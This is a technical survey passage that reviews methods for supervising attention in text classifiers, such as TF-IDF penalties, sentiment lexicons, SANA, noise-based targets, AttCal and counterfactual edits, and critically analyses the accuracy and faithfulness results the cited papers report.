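### A TF-IDF penalty on clinical notes

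Lu, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Graph Learning with Auxiliary Text for Temporal Event Prediction in Healthcare*, used TF-IDF to supervise attention in a model of hospital records. The model predicts which of 4,795 diagnosis codes a patient will receive at the next visit and, as a separate task, whether heart failure will be among them. It combines the patient's past diagnoses with the clinical notes from the latest visit, which average about 4,700 words. An attention layer summarises the notes. No encoder mixes information between words beforehand, so each attention weight applies to the word itself, which avoids one common reason for distrusting attention heatmaps.

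Lu and colleagues cited the 2019 dispute over attention as their reason for regulating the weights, and wanted a method that needed no manual work. They adapted a penalty from Danish Pruthi and colleagues, who had pushed attention away from a fixed list of words to show that heatmaps can be used to deceive. Lu and colleagues replaced the list with TF-IDF scores, expecting irrelevant words such as "patient" and "doctor" to score low.

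They first rescale the TF-IDF scores to lie between 0 and 1. With $\beta_i$ for the rescaled score of word i and $a_i$ for its attention weight, the penalty is

$$L_0 = -\sum_i \big[a_i \log \beta_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-\beta_i)\big]$$

They add it to the classification loss with a supervision weight of 0.3 for diagnoses and 0.1 for heart failure. The formula resembles a cross-entropy, but the attention weights are in the position that the target normally occupies. Rearranging it shows why this matters:

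$$L_0 = -\sum_i \log(1-\beta_i) - \sum_i a_i \log\frac{\beta_i}{1-\beta_i}$$

The first sum does not depend on the model, and the second is linear in the attention weights, so the penalty is lowest when the word with the highest TF-IDF score has all the attention. To apply the penalty to the four-word review, we can divide the TF-IDF scores by the largest and cap the top score at 0.99, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. The penalty is then 5.6 for uniform attention, 3.6 for attention equal to the normalised target and 1.3 when the place name has all the attention. Only the classification loss and the modest supervision weight limit this concentration. As with squared error, the gradient on each word's attention score is also proportional to the word's current attention weight, so it is weak for most words in a long note.

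Lu and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives their results in per cent. Recall is the share of a patient's actual diagnoses that appear among the model's top 20 predictions, and AUC is the probability that the model ranks a patient with heart failure above one without it.

| Version | Diagnosis, weighted F1 | Diagnosis, recall | Heart failure, AUC | Heart failure, F1 |
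|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 22.97 | 38.19 | 85.66 | 72.68 |
| No clinical notes | 22.10 | 37.59 | 84.53 | 71.96 |
| No disease hierarchy | 20.87 | 35.66 | 82.58 | 71.02 |
| No weights on links between diseases | 22.06 | 37.31 | 83.91 | 71.59 |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the penalty. Removing the notes also removes the attention over them, so the difference of 0.87 points in diagnosis F1 combines the effects of the notes, the attention layer and the penalty. Isolating the penalty would require comparison with a model that uses notes and ordinary attention. Lu and colleagues evidently trained one, because they show its heatmap, but they do not report its accuracy.

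Lu and colleagues' evidence on interpretability is that heatmap of part of one patient's note. With the penalty, "acute" and "HCAP" (pneumonia linked to health care) gained attention, while "patient" and "diagnosis" fell to low weights. They concluded that the method makes interpretations more accurate. But a penalty that favours rare words will lower the weight of "patient" whether or not the explanation improves. The note mentions HCAP only as one of several possible causes, and pneumonia is not among the correct predictions shown beside the note. Lu and colleagues did not ask clinicians to rate the highlights or test whether the predictions depended on the highlighted words.

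### Statistics that use the label

A statistic can take the labels into account by comparing how often a word occurs in each class. The log-odds ratio compares the odds that a negative review contains the word with the odds that a positive one does. Mutual information measures how much knowing whether the word is present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0) reduces uncertainty about the label y:

$$I(w;y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

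Suppose 500 of the 1,000 reviews are negative. The table shows the normalised targets for one possible split of the words between the classes. The log-odds column uses absolute values and adds 0.5 to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

| Word | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | TF-IDF | Log-odds | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 360 | 240 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| good | 100 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
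| dull | 18 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| (place name) | 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Log-odds ranks "dull" first but still gives the place name a weight of 0.29, based on only two reviews. Mutual information gives the name almost no weight and favours "not". However, it measures how useful a word is across the whole collection, so "dull" gets little weight even in a review where it decides the label. Both statistics still ignore context.

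Using the labels also creates a new risk. In the earlier example of "movie" and "film", a label-aware statistic would score both words highly. Supervision would then direct attention to a spurious correlation that human highlights might have countered. TF-IDF would score both words low, but only because they are common in film reviews.

In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) compared chi-squared, TF-IDF and TextRank as targets for the attention of BERT and two related models. Chi-squared takes the labels into account and ranks words almost as mutual information does when associations are weak. TextRank links words that occur close together in a text and favours those with many well-connected neighbours. After training, they removed words from each test text, starting with those that received the most attention, until the predicted label changed. The table gives the average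 fraction removed, and a lower figure means that attention better identified the words the prediction depended on.

| Attention target | Film sentiment (SST) | News topic (AG) | Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | Tweet sentiment (SemEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Chi-squared | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
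| TextRank | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Chi-squared uses the labels but still did worse than TF-IDF on four of the five datasets, and on news topics it did no better than removing words at random. TF-IDF did better than unsupervised attention on three datasets, the same on news and worse on tweets. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that TextRank did best because it scores words within each text, whereas the others rely on counts from the whole collection. Supervision with TextRank left F1 unchanged on three datasets and lowered it by one or two points on the other two.

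These figures probably make supervision look somewhat better than it is. Chrysostomou and Aletras chose the supervision weight that gave the lowest removal fraction on development data, an advantage the unsupervised model could not have. They also give only one random-removal figure per dataset, so some of the improvement may come from supervised models changing their predictions more easily no matter which words are removed.

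### Sentiment lexicons

A sentiment lexicon lists words with fixed scores for how positive or negative they are, and it reflects knowledge of the task rather than counts from the training texts. Zou, Gui and colleagues (2018), in *A Lexicon-Based Supervised Attention Model for Neural Sentiment Analysis*, merged four sources into a lexicon of 156,242 entries, which covered 96.8 per cent of the words in their three review datasets. They used the absolute value of each score, so "excellent" and "terrible" can both rank highly, and gave words outside the lexicon a score of zero. A softmax with a sharpness of 3 then gives the strongest words about 20 times the target attention weight of neutral ones. Their classifier also has attention over sentences, and the target for each sentence depends on the average score of its words.

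Dropping the sign is deliberate because the same word can be positive or negative depending on context. "Long" has a strength of 0.42, and two of the source lexicons list it as negative. That fits a one-star review about a long wait, but not a ten-star review praising a film's "long lasting" appeal. Supervision raises the attention on "long" in both cases, and the classifier has to learn from context whether the word is positive or negative. In Sun and Lu's decomposition, the lexicon influences the attention weight, while the hidden state still determines the polarity.

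Zou and colleagues compared the accuracy (in per cent) of classifiers using different sources of attention. The IMDB task has ten possible ratings and the Yelp tasks have five.

| Encoder and attention | IMDB | Yelp 2013 | Yelp 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-directional LSTM, unsupervised | 48.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| One-directional LSTM, human reading times | 48.9 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| One-directional LSTM, lexicon | 48.8 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
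| Bidirectional LSTM, uniform | 48.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, unsupervised | 49.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, lexicon | 49.4 | 65.0 | 65.1 |

With the stronger encoder, the lexicon raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points over unsupervised attention. Zou and colleagues give one figure per model, with no spread across training runs, and the standard error of accuracy on the 9,112 IMDB test reviews is about 0.5 points. The gains of 0.9 and 1.6 points on Yelp with the simpler encoder are more convincing.

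They also claimed better interpretability, but their only example was a sentence saying that Leonardo DiCaprio leaves his comfort zone and is "charismatic". Supervision shifted attention from the actor's name to "charismatic". The supervised heatmap is more plausible but perhaps less faithful. Zou and colleagues note that the name usually appears in positive reviews, so the classifier may have relied on it. A TF-IDF target could easily push attention back to the name, because names tend to be rare.

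A lexicon gives a word the same strength in every text, though counterfactual tests can refine which words it marks in each one. Another simple heuristic marks words by part of speech.

Lexicons, at least, have been compared with human rationales. In *ER-Test* (2022), Joshi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST using either human rationales for individual texts or words marked with one of two lexicons, AFINN and SenticNet. Neither kind of supervision improved results on SST itself. On reviews from Amazon, Yelp and another film dataset, most models with either kind did significantly better than the model trained without it, and the lexicons sometimes worked better than the human rationales on Yelp and film reviews. They attribute this to the lexicons' more general vocabulary, since rationales from SST partly reflect that dataset. Their experiment covered several kinds of explanation,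 not only attention.

No published study appears to compare a TF-IDF attention target with human highlights or random words in the same text classifier. Herrewijnen and colleagues reported that even random words were unexplored as a baseline for human highlights, and their 2026 comparison did not include TF-IDF. The best evidence is indirect. In the eye-tracking study by Barrett and colleagues, a target based only on word rarity achieved more than half of the gain from human gaze, but rarity is only one part of TF-IDF. Chrysostomou and Aletras included a uniform target in a related test, but no human or random targets.

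Lucas, Kangas and Havens (2024), in *Extra Global Attention Designation Using Keyword Detection in Sparse Transformer Architectures*, compared TF-IDF keywords with random words in a system that writes summaries. They placed keywords before the document and let them exchange information with every other token, while most tokens could attend only to their neighbours. With ten training examples, ten keywords raised a measure of overlap with reference summaries from 31.9 to 34.5 on scientific papers. With 100 examples from a set of research meetings, the keywords lowered it from 40.1 to 39.5. The method changes which tokens can interact and involves no attention target, so these results cannot establish how TF-IDF would compare in a classifier.

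### Building word scores into the classifier

A different approach is to make word scores part of the prediction, instead of a target for attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, did this with a method called Task-Scaling. It multiplies each hidden state by a score $s_t$ as well as by its attention weight:

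$$c = \sum_t a_t\, s_t\, h_t$$

In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the result to get the word's score, $s_t$. The score depends on the word but not on its neighbours. The model learns these scores from the classification loss alone, without an attention target.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this on five datasets with five encoders and two ways of computing attention. Accuracy stayed about the same. The effect on explanations depended on how they ranked the words:

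| Ranking and attention type | Fraction removed, ordinary model | Fraction removed, Task-Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, additive | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Attention weights, dot-product | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Attention times gradient, additive | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Attention times gradient, dot-product | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The improvement was much larger when they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. On long hospital records, removing about 44 words was enough to change the prediction, compared with 220 in the ordinary model. But plain attention weights became worse at identifying the single most important word. With dot-product attention, removing the highest-weighted word changed 4.3 per cent of predictions, down from 5.4.

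The formula suggests why. With a linear final layer, a token now contributes $a_t s_t p_t$ to the output, where $p_t$ is its polarity. Multiplying attention by its gradient captures all three factors, while a heatmap of attention weights leaves out the word score and the polarity. Task-Scaling therefore supports better explanations when attention is multiplied by its gradient, but not when readers see only the attention weights, as they usually do.

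### What BERT already encodes about word frequency

A TF-IDF target may also add little information that a pretrained model doesn't already encode. In *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained linear models to predict a token's IDF from BERT's internal vectors, using a collection of 3.2 million documents. The correlation between predicted and true IDF was about 0.97 for BERT's input embeddings. It declined through the layers, and by the last layer it was 0.80 in ordinary BERT and 0.90 in the better of two versions tuned for search.

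They also checked whether attention from the special token in the last layer favours rare words. In ordinary BERT it hardly does, with correlations between −0.35 and 0.08 across the 12 heads. After tuning for search, a few heads favoured rare words quite strongly, with correlations up to 0.53. But eight of the 12 heads still had negative correlations in each tuned model, some below −0.5. Pushing every head towards TF-IDF would therefore work against what most heads had learned, even for search, where rare words are especially useful.

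Choi, Lim and colleagues tried a few simple ways of using IDF to regularise training, including a penalty meant to preserve IDF information in BERT's upper layers. None improved search results. They suggest that BERT may already have enough of this information, though their methods may also have been too simple. Because they tested document ranking, their finding does not show that a TF-IDF attention loss would fail in classification.

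### Scores from a large language model

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) replaces fixed statistics with scores that a language model helps to produce for each text. The task is to sort short requests into dozens of intents, some of them very similar. Mutual information would favour the word "alarm" because it distinguishes requests about alarms from most others. But "alarm" can appear both in requests to set an alarm and in questions about one, so telling these apart takes a word such as "check".

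The method, called CAP, gives the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model the task instructions, the full list of labels and a text with some words removed. It records the probability of the correct label for many such versions, then fits a linear model that relates this probability to the words present. The coefficients become the word scores. The hybrid version combines these scores with those from two existing attribution methods, LIME and integrated gradients. LIME also removes words and fits a linear model, but here without the list of labels. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, using a small RoBERTa classifier already trained on the task.

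A squared-error loss then aligns a new RoBERTa classifier's integrated gradients with these scores during training. The loss does not use attention weights, so the method is only related to attention supervision. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The altered texts contain misleading keywords from another intent.

| Source of scores | HWU64, 5 examples per intent | Banking77, 5 examples | Clinc150, 5 examples | Banking77, all data | Banking77, all data, altered texts |
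|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 70.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.0 | 79.1 | 89.6 | 93.0 | 77.9 |
| LIME | 77.1 | 78.5 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 75.9 |
| CAP | 76.6 | 78.8 | 89.2 | 93.4 | 78.2 |
| All three | 79.1 | 78.6 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 85.0 |

On Banking77 with all the data, removing the words that integrated gradients ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence by 68 per cent with the hybrid scores and 57 per cent without them. Keeping only those words reduced its confidence by 24 per cent with the hybrid scores and 36 per cent without them. This suggests that the hybrid scores made explanations from integrated gradients more faithful, but the result does not cover explanations from attention.

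The largest gain, almost 15 points on altered texts, calls for some caution because CAP's own scores guided the choice of which intents to confuse. With five examples per intent, integrated gradients alone did slightly better than CAP on all three datasets, even though they come from a small classifier trained on the same examples and use no outside knowledge. Much of the improvement may therefore not depend on the language model. The experiments include no TF-IDF, human or random scores, so they don't show whether querying a language model many times per text is better than using a statistic such as TF-IDF, which requires no such queries.

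## How do counterfactual tests and edits supply a target?

A sentiment lexicon scores "quick" the same way in every review, whether or not the word matters to the label. A counterfactual test can check its importance in one particular text, by changing something and seeing what happens to the prediction. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for three quite different operations:

| Operation | Applied to "I hate this movie" | What it tests |
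|---|---|---|
| Lowering an attention weight | Same text, with the weight of "hate" set to zero | Whether the output depends on the hidden state at that position |
| Masking or perturbing a word | "I ___ this movie", or noise added to the embedding of "hate" | Whether the output depends on the word |
| Editing the text until its label flips | "I love this movie" | Whether the correct label depends on the word |

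Lowering an attention weight or masking a word tests what the classifier relies on, while a person's edit shows what the label depends on. If a classifier has learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a negative review, masking "movie" would change its prediction, so a target built from masking would direct attention to that word. The heatmap might become more faithful, but the spurious correlation would remain. A person asked to make the review positive would have no reason to change "movie" and would replace a word like "hate" instead. A target built from edits would therefore favour "hate", which is more plausible but does not show what the classifier uses.

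### SANA: testing each mark by removing its weight

Choi and colleagues call their method SANA, short for sample-level attention adaptation. It starts with marks on a vocabulary instead of on individual texts. For film reviews the marks come from a sentiment lexicon, and for newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey they come from a program that recognises names. This is much cheaper than highlighting, since the IMDB reviews contain about 5 million word occurrences but only 124,000 distinct words. But the marks ignore context, so SANA tests them in each training text:

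1. Turn the marks into a target, using a softmax with a sharpness λ of 3 (5 for the newsgroups), and train the classifier on the joint loss.
2. For each marked word, set its attention weight to zero, rescale the other weights to sum to 1, and recompute the prediction from the same hidden states.
3. Measure how far the prediction moved. If it moved by less than 0.3, halve the word's mark in that text.
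4. After testing every text, double λ, rebuild the targets and train again. Repeat for up to five rounds.

The measure in step 3 is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}, \bar{y}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |\hat{y}_c - \bar{y}_c|$$

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.80 probability of being negative and a 0.20 probability of being positive, and removing the weight of "quick" changes these to 0.74 and 0.26. The distance between the two predictions is half of 0.06 + 0.06, or 0.06. This is below 0.3, so the mark on "quick" falls from 1 to 0.5.

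Choi and colleagues give the decay factor as 0.5 in their description of the method but as 2.0 in their list of settings. Multiplying by 2.0 would strengthen the marks of words that fail the test, so they presumably meant dividing by 2.0.

Because λ doubles while the marks of failing words are halved, SANA works mainly by promoting the words that pass. The softmax depends on the product of λ and the mark, which stays at 3 for a word that fails and rises to 6 for a word that passes. A failing word therefore keeps about 20 times the target weight of an unmarked word, while a passing word rises to about 400 times. In a ten-word text with two marked words, each starts with 42 per cent of the target. If one passes and the other fails, the passing word's share rises to 93 per cent and the failing word's falls to 5 per cent. If both fail, the target does not change.

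Choi and colleagues tested SANA on a bidirectional GRU, a slightly simpler relative of the LSTM. They also tried it without a lexicon, using an unsupervised model's own attention as the starting target. Accuracy in per cent:

| Attention target | SST2 | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.96 | 88.07 | 86.04 |
| Lexicon or name marks | 85.12 | 89.30 | 87.19 |
| Lexicon or name marks, with SANA | 85.72 | 90.10 | 89.13 |
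| Unsupervised model's attention | 83.53 | 86.93 | 85.12 |
| Unsupervised model's attention, with SANA | 84.35 | 88.03 | 88.23 |

On the two sentiment datasets, the marks account for more than half of the total gain. Without a lexicon, SANA performs about as well as the unsupervised model, so the counterfactual test seems to add little for sentiment unless there are good marks to refine. It helped more on the newsgroups, but those two groups contain only about 1,900 posts, so the 1.9-point gain amounts to at most a few dozen posts. The IMDB gain is more reliable because the test set has 25,000 reviews, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points.

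Choi and colleagues argue that cheap vocabulary marks, refined by a machine in their method SANA, can beat highlights on individual texts. For the comparison, a worker highlighted 500 IMDB reviews. With that little training data, the highlights gave higher accuracy than the unrefined vocabulary marks. SANA's advantage came from the fact that it could use 1,000 or more reviews, for which there were no highlights. This is a good argument about cost, but it does not show that a highlight is a worse signal than a vocabulary mark.

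### What removing a weight can miss

Setting a word's weight to zero does not remove the word from the classifier, because neighbouring hidden states also carry information about it. In the earlier example, if all the negative polarity is at "hate", setting its weight of 0.475 to zero raises the probability of "positive" from 13 to 50 per cent, a distance of 0.37, so the word passes the test. If the polarity is spread evenly over the four positions, the probability stays at 12 per cent and "hate" fails, even though the prediction depends entirely on that word.

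Choi and colleagues recognise that a word's hidden state also contains information about surrounding words. SANA's gain rose from 0.47 to 0.83 points when they added a residual connection, a shortcut between recurrent layers that helps preserve each word's identity. This fits the idea that mixing information between words weakens the counterfactual test.

Testing one word at a time also misses words that support each other. Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, give the example of an "interesting and important" film. If each adjective has an attention weight of 0.4 and a polarity of 4, and the remaining words have a polarity of 0, the predicted probability that the review is positive is 96 per cent. Removing the weight of either adjective lowers this only to 94 per cent, so neither passes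 the test. Song and colleagues instead search for groups of up to three words, though they use the groups to generate training texts rather than to supervise attention.

Choi and colleagues also claim that SANA makes attention a better explanation. In one test, they shuffled the attention weights on test texts and measured the total variation distance between the original and new predictions. Predictions changed most often with SANA. But this test closely resembles the training criterion, which also selected words by changing attention weights and measuring that distance. Doubling λ also concentrates the attention, and shuffling concentrated weights will usually change the output more, whichever words hold them. The result suggests that SANA's output depends more on its attention weights. It is weaker evidence that the classifier uses the words that receive those weights, since the test never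 changed the hidden states.

They also compared attention with C-Shapley, an attribution method that averages a word's effect over different combinations of neighbouring words. On IMDB, the KL divergence between the two was 52.62 for unsupervised attention, 12.69 with the lexicon and 8.86 with SANA. This evidence is more independent, though the lexicon alone produced 91 per cent of the improvement.

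These numbers are strangely large. Choi and colleagues cut the reviews at 180 words, and the KL divergence of any distribution over 180 words from uniform attention is at most ln 180, about 5.2. If the figures are ordinary KL divergences, uniform attention would therefore have scored better than SANA. The measure heavily penalises near-zero attention on any word with some Shapley importance, so the improvement may mostly mean that the supervised models ignored fewer words. The figures may also be on another scale, because Shapley scores can be negative and Choi and colleagues do not explain how they turned them into a distribution.

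Their evidence on robustness has a similar weakness. They altered test texts to fool a classifier and found that accuracy fell least with SANA. On SST2 and the newsgroups, however, every model scored between 47 and 51 per cent even on the unaltered versions of those texts, which is no better than guessing between two classes, so a small drop is little evidence of robustness. On IMDB, accuracy fell by 4.1 points both with SANA and with the lexicon alone.

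### Masking words or adding noise to them

Masking a word avoids the problem of mixed hidden states, because the encoder processes the text again without that word. But a text with a gap is unlike the training data, so the prediction may change just because the input is odd. In *C2L* (2022), Choi, Jeong and colleagues fill the gap with another word, and point out that a single replacement can also mislead. If a classifier wrongly treats "noisy" as positive, replacing "boring" with "noisy" gives a misleading result for "boring".

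Choi, Jeong and colleagues have BERT propose four replacements for a word, and accept the original word as important only if the predicted labels split evenly between the classes. They used the selected words to make pairs of similar and contrasting texts for training, and did not supervise attention. They trained BERT on 1,700 film reviews and tested it on versions that people had edited to reverse the label. Accuracy was 89.3 per cent for ordinary BERT, 92.0 with a single replacement judged by total variation distance, and 92.6 with four replacements. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 2.2 points, so these results do not establish that four replacements are better than one.

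Feng, Lin and Ma (2023), in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*, do turn such a test into an attention target. They keep every word but add random noise to its embedding, on the assumption that important words tolerate less noise. With the trained classifier frozen, they adjust the amount of noise $\sigma_i$ on each word to minimise

$$\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{y} - y \rVert^2 - \rho \sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

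Here h and y are the text's representation and prediction without noise, and $\tilde{h}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the same quantities with noise. The first two terms keep the representation and prediction nearly unchanged, while the last, with weight ρ = 0.1, rewards adding noise. Adding noise to all the words at once should make it easier to detect words that support each other than testing each word separately.

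A word's importance is then $1 - \sigma_i / \max_j \sigma_j$, and a softmax turns the importances into a target. If the words of "I hate this movie" tolerate noise of 0.8, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5, their importances are 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0.5, and their target weights are 0.20, 0.37, 0.16 and 0.27. The classifier trains again with a KL loss towards this target, and the process can repeat.

These targets are nearly flat, like plain softmax targets built from human marks, because importances lie between 0 and 1 and the sharpness is 1. In an SST2 sentence of average length (19 words), a word that tolerates no noise gets at most 13 per cent of the target, even if every other word tolerates the maximum noise. Uniform attention would give it 5 per cent. In an IMDB review of average length (280 words), the word's maximum share is 1 per cent.

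The method nevertheless raised accuracy for every model in the table, which shows per cent before and after supervision:

| Model | IMDB | SST2 | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | 87.21 → 89.14 | 83.42 → 85.72 | 82.20 → 83.65 |
| BERT, small | 90.81 → 91.73 | 88.85 → 90.17 | 88.53 → 89.92 |
| BERT, base | 92.92 → 93.48 | 91.71 → 92.20 | 91.71 → 92.55 |
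| ELECTRA, base | 93.48 → 93.87 | 94.67 → 95.43 | 93.44 → 94.06 |

For the transformers, Feng and colleagues averaged attention over all heads and layers before comparing it with the target. For each dataset, they searched up to 24 combinations of supervision weight and number of rounds, neither of which can be tuned in a model without attention supervision. Some test sets are also small. BERT's gain of 1.2 points on TREC, a question-classification dataset, is six questions out of 500.

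Feng and colleagues conclude that noise finds important words more accurately than SANA does. But the SANA scores they quote, 88.03 on IMDB and 84.35 on SST2, are for the version without a lexicon. With a lexicon, SANA scored 90.10 and 85.72, which beats their LSTM on IMDB and matches it on SST2. Their comparison is reasonable among methods that use no outside resources, but it does not show that noise is a better test. They also criticise SANA for creating unnatural texts by masking, but SANA changes the attention weights and leaves the text intact.

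The two methods raised IMDB accuracy by almost the same amount, 2.0 points for SANA with a lexicon and 1.9 for noise, although one uses very concentrated targets and the other nearly flat ones. This makes it doubtful that either gain depends on finding the right distribution over words.

Targets that come from the classifier itself also inherit its mistakes. When Feng and colleagues trained BERT on very small fractions of the data, its predictions were poor and supervision helped little, which they attribute to meaningless targets. The gains were largest with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the data. On interpretability, they show heatmaps of five SST2 sentences. In one, "drowsy" gains attention and the prediction becomes correct. They did not test whether predictions depended on the highlighted words.

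### Learning attention from the effects of deletion

Liu's *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* trains attention without specifying a target for each text. Its method, AttCal, treats attention weights as deletion probabilities. It samples a few tokens according to those probabilities, deletes them, and assigns a reward that grows with how far the text's representation moves in a space trained on the task's labels. A policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique, then raises the attention on tokens whose deletion earned a high reward. Training changes only the parameters that compute attention, which make up 3.2 per cent of the parameters in RoBERTa-base.

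Liu wants attention to become proportional to each token's sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the token is deleted. But the expected reward for deleting one token is $\sum_i a_i b_i$, where $a_i$ is token i's attention weight and $b_i$ is its sensitivity. This is linear in the attention weights, like the TF-IDF penalty that Lu and colleagues used on clinical notes, so it is highest when the most sensitive token has all the attention. For three tokens with sensitivities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, proportional attention gives an expected reward of 0.46, while putting all the attention on the first token gives 0.6.

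AttCal also subtracts a penalty when a deletion increases the classification loss. This may limit the concentration, but deleting a decisive word usually increases the loss, so the penalty discourages attention to some of the words the method is meant to find.

Liu compared several kinds of supervision on RoBERTa-base, including de-biased attention supervision, which tries to remove spurious correlations from the target. Accuracy in per cent:

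| Attention supervision | AG News | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.87 | 86.28 | 90.38 |
| TF-IDF | 89.32 | 88.06 | 89.32 |
| SANA | 85.12 | 82.64 | 85.27 |
| De-biased | 91.57 | 88.32 | 90.18 |
| AttCal | 92.12 | 88.68 | 91.33 |

AttCal scores highest each time, beating the next best method by 0.25 to 0.95 points. The SANA scores look unreliable. SANA reached 90.10 per cent on IMDB with a GRU in the original experiments, so 82.64 with a much stronger pretrained model probably reflects a problem in the reimplementation. Liu also gives a second, much lower set of results for RoBERTa-base on AG News (83.1 per cent for the baseline and 84.8 for AttCal) without explaining the difference.

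The gains on larger models are bigger but also hard to interpret. For Llama3-8B on SST-2, Liu claims a 15.8 per cent improvement, but the detailed results show accuracy rising from 75.2 to 84.0, or 8.8 points. Both scores are well below the 91.7 per cent that Feng and colleagues obtained from plain BERT, so much of the improvement may come from adapting a poorly fitted model to the task.

AttCal's accuracy also depends on how many tokens it deletes at a time. With Qwen3-8B on AG News, deleting three tokens at a time gave 86.2 per cent accuracy, but deleting 15 gave 81.3, below the unmodified model's 83.1. The method assumes that the effects of individual deletions roughly add up, which is less likely when more tokens are deleted together.

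Liu's tests of the explanations are more encouraging. Masking the three most-attended tokens reduced the similarity between the original and masked texts by an average of 25.8 per cent with AttCal and 13.3 per cent with unsupervised attention, although AttCal is trained with a reward for almost exactly this effect. In a more independent test, which masked all but the top 5 per cent of tokens, accuracy was 70.9 per cent with AttCal and 61.9 per cent without supervision, so AttCal does seem to direct attention to more informative words. On 100 SST-2 sentences, the overlap between the top three tokens and the words annotators chose rose from 0.43 to 0.68 with AttCal.

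A counterfactual can also enter the training loss directly. *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis* (Rašajski et al., 2026) runs a classifier of facial images once with its learned attention weights and once with random ones, subtracts the second output from the first, and trains the difference to predict the correct label. This rewards attention for changing the output in a way that helps predict the label. It does not specify where the attention should go, so attention to a spurious cue could also be rewarded.

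### Texts that people edit

Human edits give information that a classifier cannot give about itself. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to revise film reviews to fit the opposite label, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The training set contained 1,707 reviews, each paired with its edited version.

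The pairs weaken spurious correlations because a word that survives the edit appears once under each label. "Horror" and "romantic", for example, had been strong predictors for a linear classifier but stopped being so once it trained on both versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two other classifiers with the same amount of training data:

| Classifier and training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon reviews |
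|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| LSTM, 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| BERT, 3,400 original | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| BERT, 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The gains on Amazon reviews matter most because nobody had edited those texts. BERT lost 1.7 points on the original reviews, presumably because some correlations that don't hold elsewhere still help there.

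Mixing the edited texts into the training set does not tell the classifier which texts belong together. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use the pairing as an additional signal. If x and x′ are the vectors of a text and its edited version, their loss is

$$L_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot (x' - x)}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

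where g is the gradient of the output with respect to x. The loss falls as the gradient lines up with the edit, so that the classifier becomes most sensitive to the kind of change that reversed the label. Their sentiment classifier represents a text by the average of its word vectors. For "I hate this movie" and "I love this movie", the three shared words cancel, and x′ − x is a quarter of the difference between the vectors for "love" and "hate". There is no attention layer, and the loss does not record where in the text the edit occurred.

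They compared this with training on the original and edited texts without the gradient loss, and with a control that applied the loss to random pairs. Accuracy in per cent:

| Training | IMDb, original | IMDb, edited | Yelp | SNLI, original | SNLI, edited | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited texts added | 82.0 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 39.1 | 57.8 | 42.4 |
| With gradient loss | 83.8 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 44.4 | 61.2 | 46.8 |
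| With gradient loss, random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 40.4 | 58.6 | 45.7 |

Teney and colleagues take the collapse with random pairs on IMDb as confirmation that the true pairs carry the useful information. But the best weight for the gradient loss was 20 on IMDb and only 0.01 on SNLI, and a wrong signal weighted that heavily on IMDb could easily prevent learning. On SNLI the random pairs did no harm, and they produced three quarters of the gain on MultiNLI, a dataset the classifier had not trained on. Some of the benefit there may come from constraining the gradient, whichever pairs are used. The classifiers were also very simple, as the SNLI scores suggest, so the gains may not carry over to BERT.

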